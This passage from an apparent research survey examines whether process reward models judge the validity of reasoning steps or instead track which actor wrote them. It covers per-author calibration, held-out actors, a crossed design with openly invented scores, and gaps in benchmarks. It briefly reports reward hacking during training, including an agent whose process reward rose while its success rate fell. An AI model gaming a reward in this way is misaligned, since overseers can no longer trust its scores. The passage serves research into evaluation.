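Some of the change can come from how a developer combines the step scores. If four steps average 0.6 and someone adds two restatements that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7, even though the original four scores haven't changed. Rewriting can also damage the reasoning. Three annotators reviewed 500 of the altered solutions. They found the reasoning still valid in 99% of solutions with added phrases and 96% with restatements, but only 89% with reordered steps.

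One model wrote all the original solutions, so the experiment shows that the PRMs react to style but not that they recognise particular authors. A more direct test of author recognition would have two authors rewrite each other's steps without changing the content.

### Calibration for each actor

If an evaluator gives every answer in the two-author example a score of 0.6, and 60% of the answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated on the pooled answers. But the score is 0.3 too low for the first author and 0.3 too high for the second. The remedy is to group each actor's scores separately and compare them with that actor's own success rate, as Park and colleagues did for six models. If the evaluator is well calibrated only for the policy that labelled its training data, it has probably learned that policy's chances of success.

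A test of an evaluator that judges validity should instead compare its scores with the share of steps that are valid, because those scores can be right even when the actor rarely succeeds.

Choosing a cutoff raises the same issue. When Jia and colleagues tested evaluators whose scores weren't direct predictions of correctness, they used the cutoff that gave the best result on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The solutions came from twelve models, and a single cutoff works equally well for all of them only if the evaluator's errors don't depend on which model wrote the solution.

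For evaluators that give verdicts instead of probabilities, the best figures to report are the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, separately for each author. The reliability of a "correct" verdict is a worse measure because it can differ between authors even when the evaluator treats them alike. If an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from both authors in the example, its "correct" verdicts are right 96% of the time for the first author and 56% for the second.

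Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models check answers written by all 15. The checkers accepted most correct answers regardless of who wrote them, but they missed far more mistakes by strong writers than by weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used only problems that every writer had answered incorrectly at least once.

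This result may reflect trust in a strong author, but the weak and strong models also made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early oversight and then reason consistently from it. The strong models' subtler mistakes or more convincing style could explain the result. Putting the same mistake in both writers' wording would help separate these explanations.

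### Actors the evaluator has never seen

An evaluator may work well on the actors in its training data and fail on others. Researchers can check this by training it without the strongest actors, then without one whole model family, and testing it each time on the actors left out. Leaving out individual models at random is too easy a test, because a similar model of about the same strength usually remains in the training data.

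Strong models' mistakes are much harder to catch, so an evaluator's lower score on a stronger actor isn't enough to show that it relied on familiar actors. A fair comparison needs a second evaluator trained on the held-out actor with the same amount of data, as in Xiao and colleagues' study. If both evaluators do equally badly, the held-out actor's work is hard to judge.

Zhang and colleagues moved V0 from weaker to stronger models and from early to late checkpoints, and its AUC stayed fairly steady. But V0 always has a record of the new policy's past results, so the same test would be harder for an evaluator without one.

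Models from different families can share a teacher. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B were both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so holding out every Llama model could still leave an actor with the same teacher in the evaluator's training data.

### A crossed design

One experiment can combine most of these tests. It presents several steps of known validity, each in two authors' wording, and has two completers continue from every version. The example below uses the sum-of-squares problem and adds a fourth step, D, which sets the sum equal to (1 + 2 + … + 20)², or 44,100. All the success rates and scores are invented.

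| Step | Valid | Success rate, strong completer | Success rate, weak completer | Score, strong author's wording | Score, weak author's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identity with cubes | yes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B: list of squares | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| C: list with a slip | no | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| D: square of the sum | no | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

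The evaluator's scores seem to follow the strong completer's success rate rather than the validity of the step. Validity could explain why the valid steps average 0.81 and the invalid ones 0.55, but not why C and D, which are both invalid, differ by 0.32 when B, which is valid, differs from C by only 0.08. Both gaps are exactly 0.8 times the corresponding gap in the strong completer's success rate, so validity isn't needed to explain them. The weak completer's success rates fit the scores badly, because it does much better from B than from A, but A has the higher score.

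Each step also scores 0.15 lower when it is written in the weak author's style. The steps rank in the same order within each author's column, but the invalid step C in the strong author's wording (0.78) outranks both valid steps in the weak author's wording (0.75 and 0.71). This evaluator's score reflects how likely the strong completer is to succeed, with a penalty for the weak author's style.

The table assumes that a step's wording doesn't affect the completers' success. To check this, both completers should continue from both wordings, at least for a sample of steps. If they do worse from the weak author's wording, the lower scores might be accurate forecasts instead of a bias.

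#### How many rollouts it takes

A success rate measured from *K* rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}$$

At a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64. The strong completer's rates from B and C differ by 0.10, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.18 with 8 rollouts per step and 0.06 with 64. Even 64 rollouts per step wouldn't reliably separate this pair.

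Averaging over more steps reduces the number of rollouts needed per step. With 100 pairs like B and C, 8 rollouts per step would bring the standard error of the average difference down to about 0.02. Conflict sets and regressions still need many rollouts per step, because they use each step's own rate. A full design with 200 steps, two wordings, two completers and 64 rollouts per combination takes 51,200 completions.

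### Why best-of-N and training results can't settle the question

Best-of-N usually compares answers that one actor gave to the same question, so an evaluator's opinion of the actor cancels out. It also checks only the final answer, which is probably why the Qwen team's ranking of label sources reversed under Best-of-N.

The result also depends on the rule for combining step scores into one score for the solution. A solution with four steps that each score 0.90 beats one with eight steps at 0.93 if you multiply the scores (0.66 against 0.56), but loses if you take their geometric mean. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared these two rules using the same Qwen PRM and the same 32 solutions to each problem. On 500 GSM8K problems, each rule picked 447 right answers, but they chose different solutions for 121. On MATH-500, they picked 372 and 369 right answers and chose different solutions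 for 216. Rules with similar accuracy can therefore select different reasoning for many problems.

The gain from using an evaluator to select outputs depends on the actor as well as the evaluator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-N with four image generators and found that a reward model that ranked near the top with one generator could rank in the middle with another. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out wrong answers by two Gemma 2 models on fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering narrowed the larger model's lead from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

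Training results are even harder to interpret because, as Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, they depend on both the reward model's quality and how well the training worked. Unstable training can make a good reward model look bad, and reward hacking can make a flawed one look good. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell. In *RRC* (2026), reward models that write out their judgments ranked answers much better than ones that only output a score, but using their judgments as training scores brought only marginal gains. Progress rewards can also train a policy well without measuring validity at all.

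Wang and colleagues propose a test that needs no reinforcement learning on the reward model. They build a series of policies, each better than the last, and check whether the reward model's average scores put them in the right order. This works for choosing a reward model to train on, but it can't detect the actor shortcut. An evaluator that recognised each policy and scored all of that policy's work by its average record would still order the policies perfectly on runs of equal length.

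### Which benchmarks vary the actor

Most benchmarks contain work by several actors but don't report results for each. ProcessBench, for example, reports scores by problem set. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), PRMBench compares an evaluator's scores with expert annotations on qualities such as soundness, and MR-Ben tests error-finding in subjects such as physics and medicine. PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, so they vary little in who wrote them. *RewardBench 2* includes answers by people and 20 models but reports results by subject. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether paraphrasing the prompt changes a reward model's ranking of the answers, but it doesn't paraphrase the answers.

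Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AURORA*, built UniversalBench partly because ProcessBench has few long solutions and tests only for the first mistake. Seven policies generated the solutions, and annotators labelled them in full, including those that recover from a wrong path. The paper reports results by problem source and reasoning length, but only one source, a set of olympiad problems, has both short and long solutions. On those problems, Qwen's consensus-filtered PRM scored 73.7 on short solutions and 60.2 on long ones, while Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 24.3 and 49.3. Solution style seems to matter a lot, in opposite directions for different PRMs. The short and long solutions may also differ in how many steps are wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which policy wrote them.

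| Benchmark or study | Who wrote the work | Separate results by author | Same content, new wording | Success rates from partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 12 models | no | no | no |
| UniversalBench (Tan and colleagues) | 7 policies | only long and short | no | no |
| *RewardBench 2* | 20 models and people | no | no | no |
| Feng and colleagues | 6 models, or 1 | only mixed and single | no | no |
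| Shihab and colleagues | 1 model | not applicable | yes | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models | yes | no | no |
| Park and colleagues | 6 models | yes | no | yes, by the author itself |

Papers from 2026 vary the policy more often, mostly by repeating best-of-N with different policies. Jia and colleagues used answers by Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tested its PRM in best-of-N and beam search with familiar policies and an unfamiliar one, Llama-3.2-3B. These experiments show whether an evaluator stays useful when the actor changes, but for the reasons above they can't show whether it judges validity.

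Anyone who knows which model wrote each ProcessBench solution could regroup existing results by author with very little work. They could then measure acceptance and rejection rates for each author, and ranking within each author's work. Conflict sets would still need new rollouts from the policy that labelled the evaluator's training data. Outside researchers can sample that policy only if the developer has identified it and made it available.
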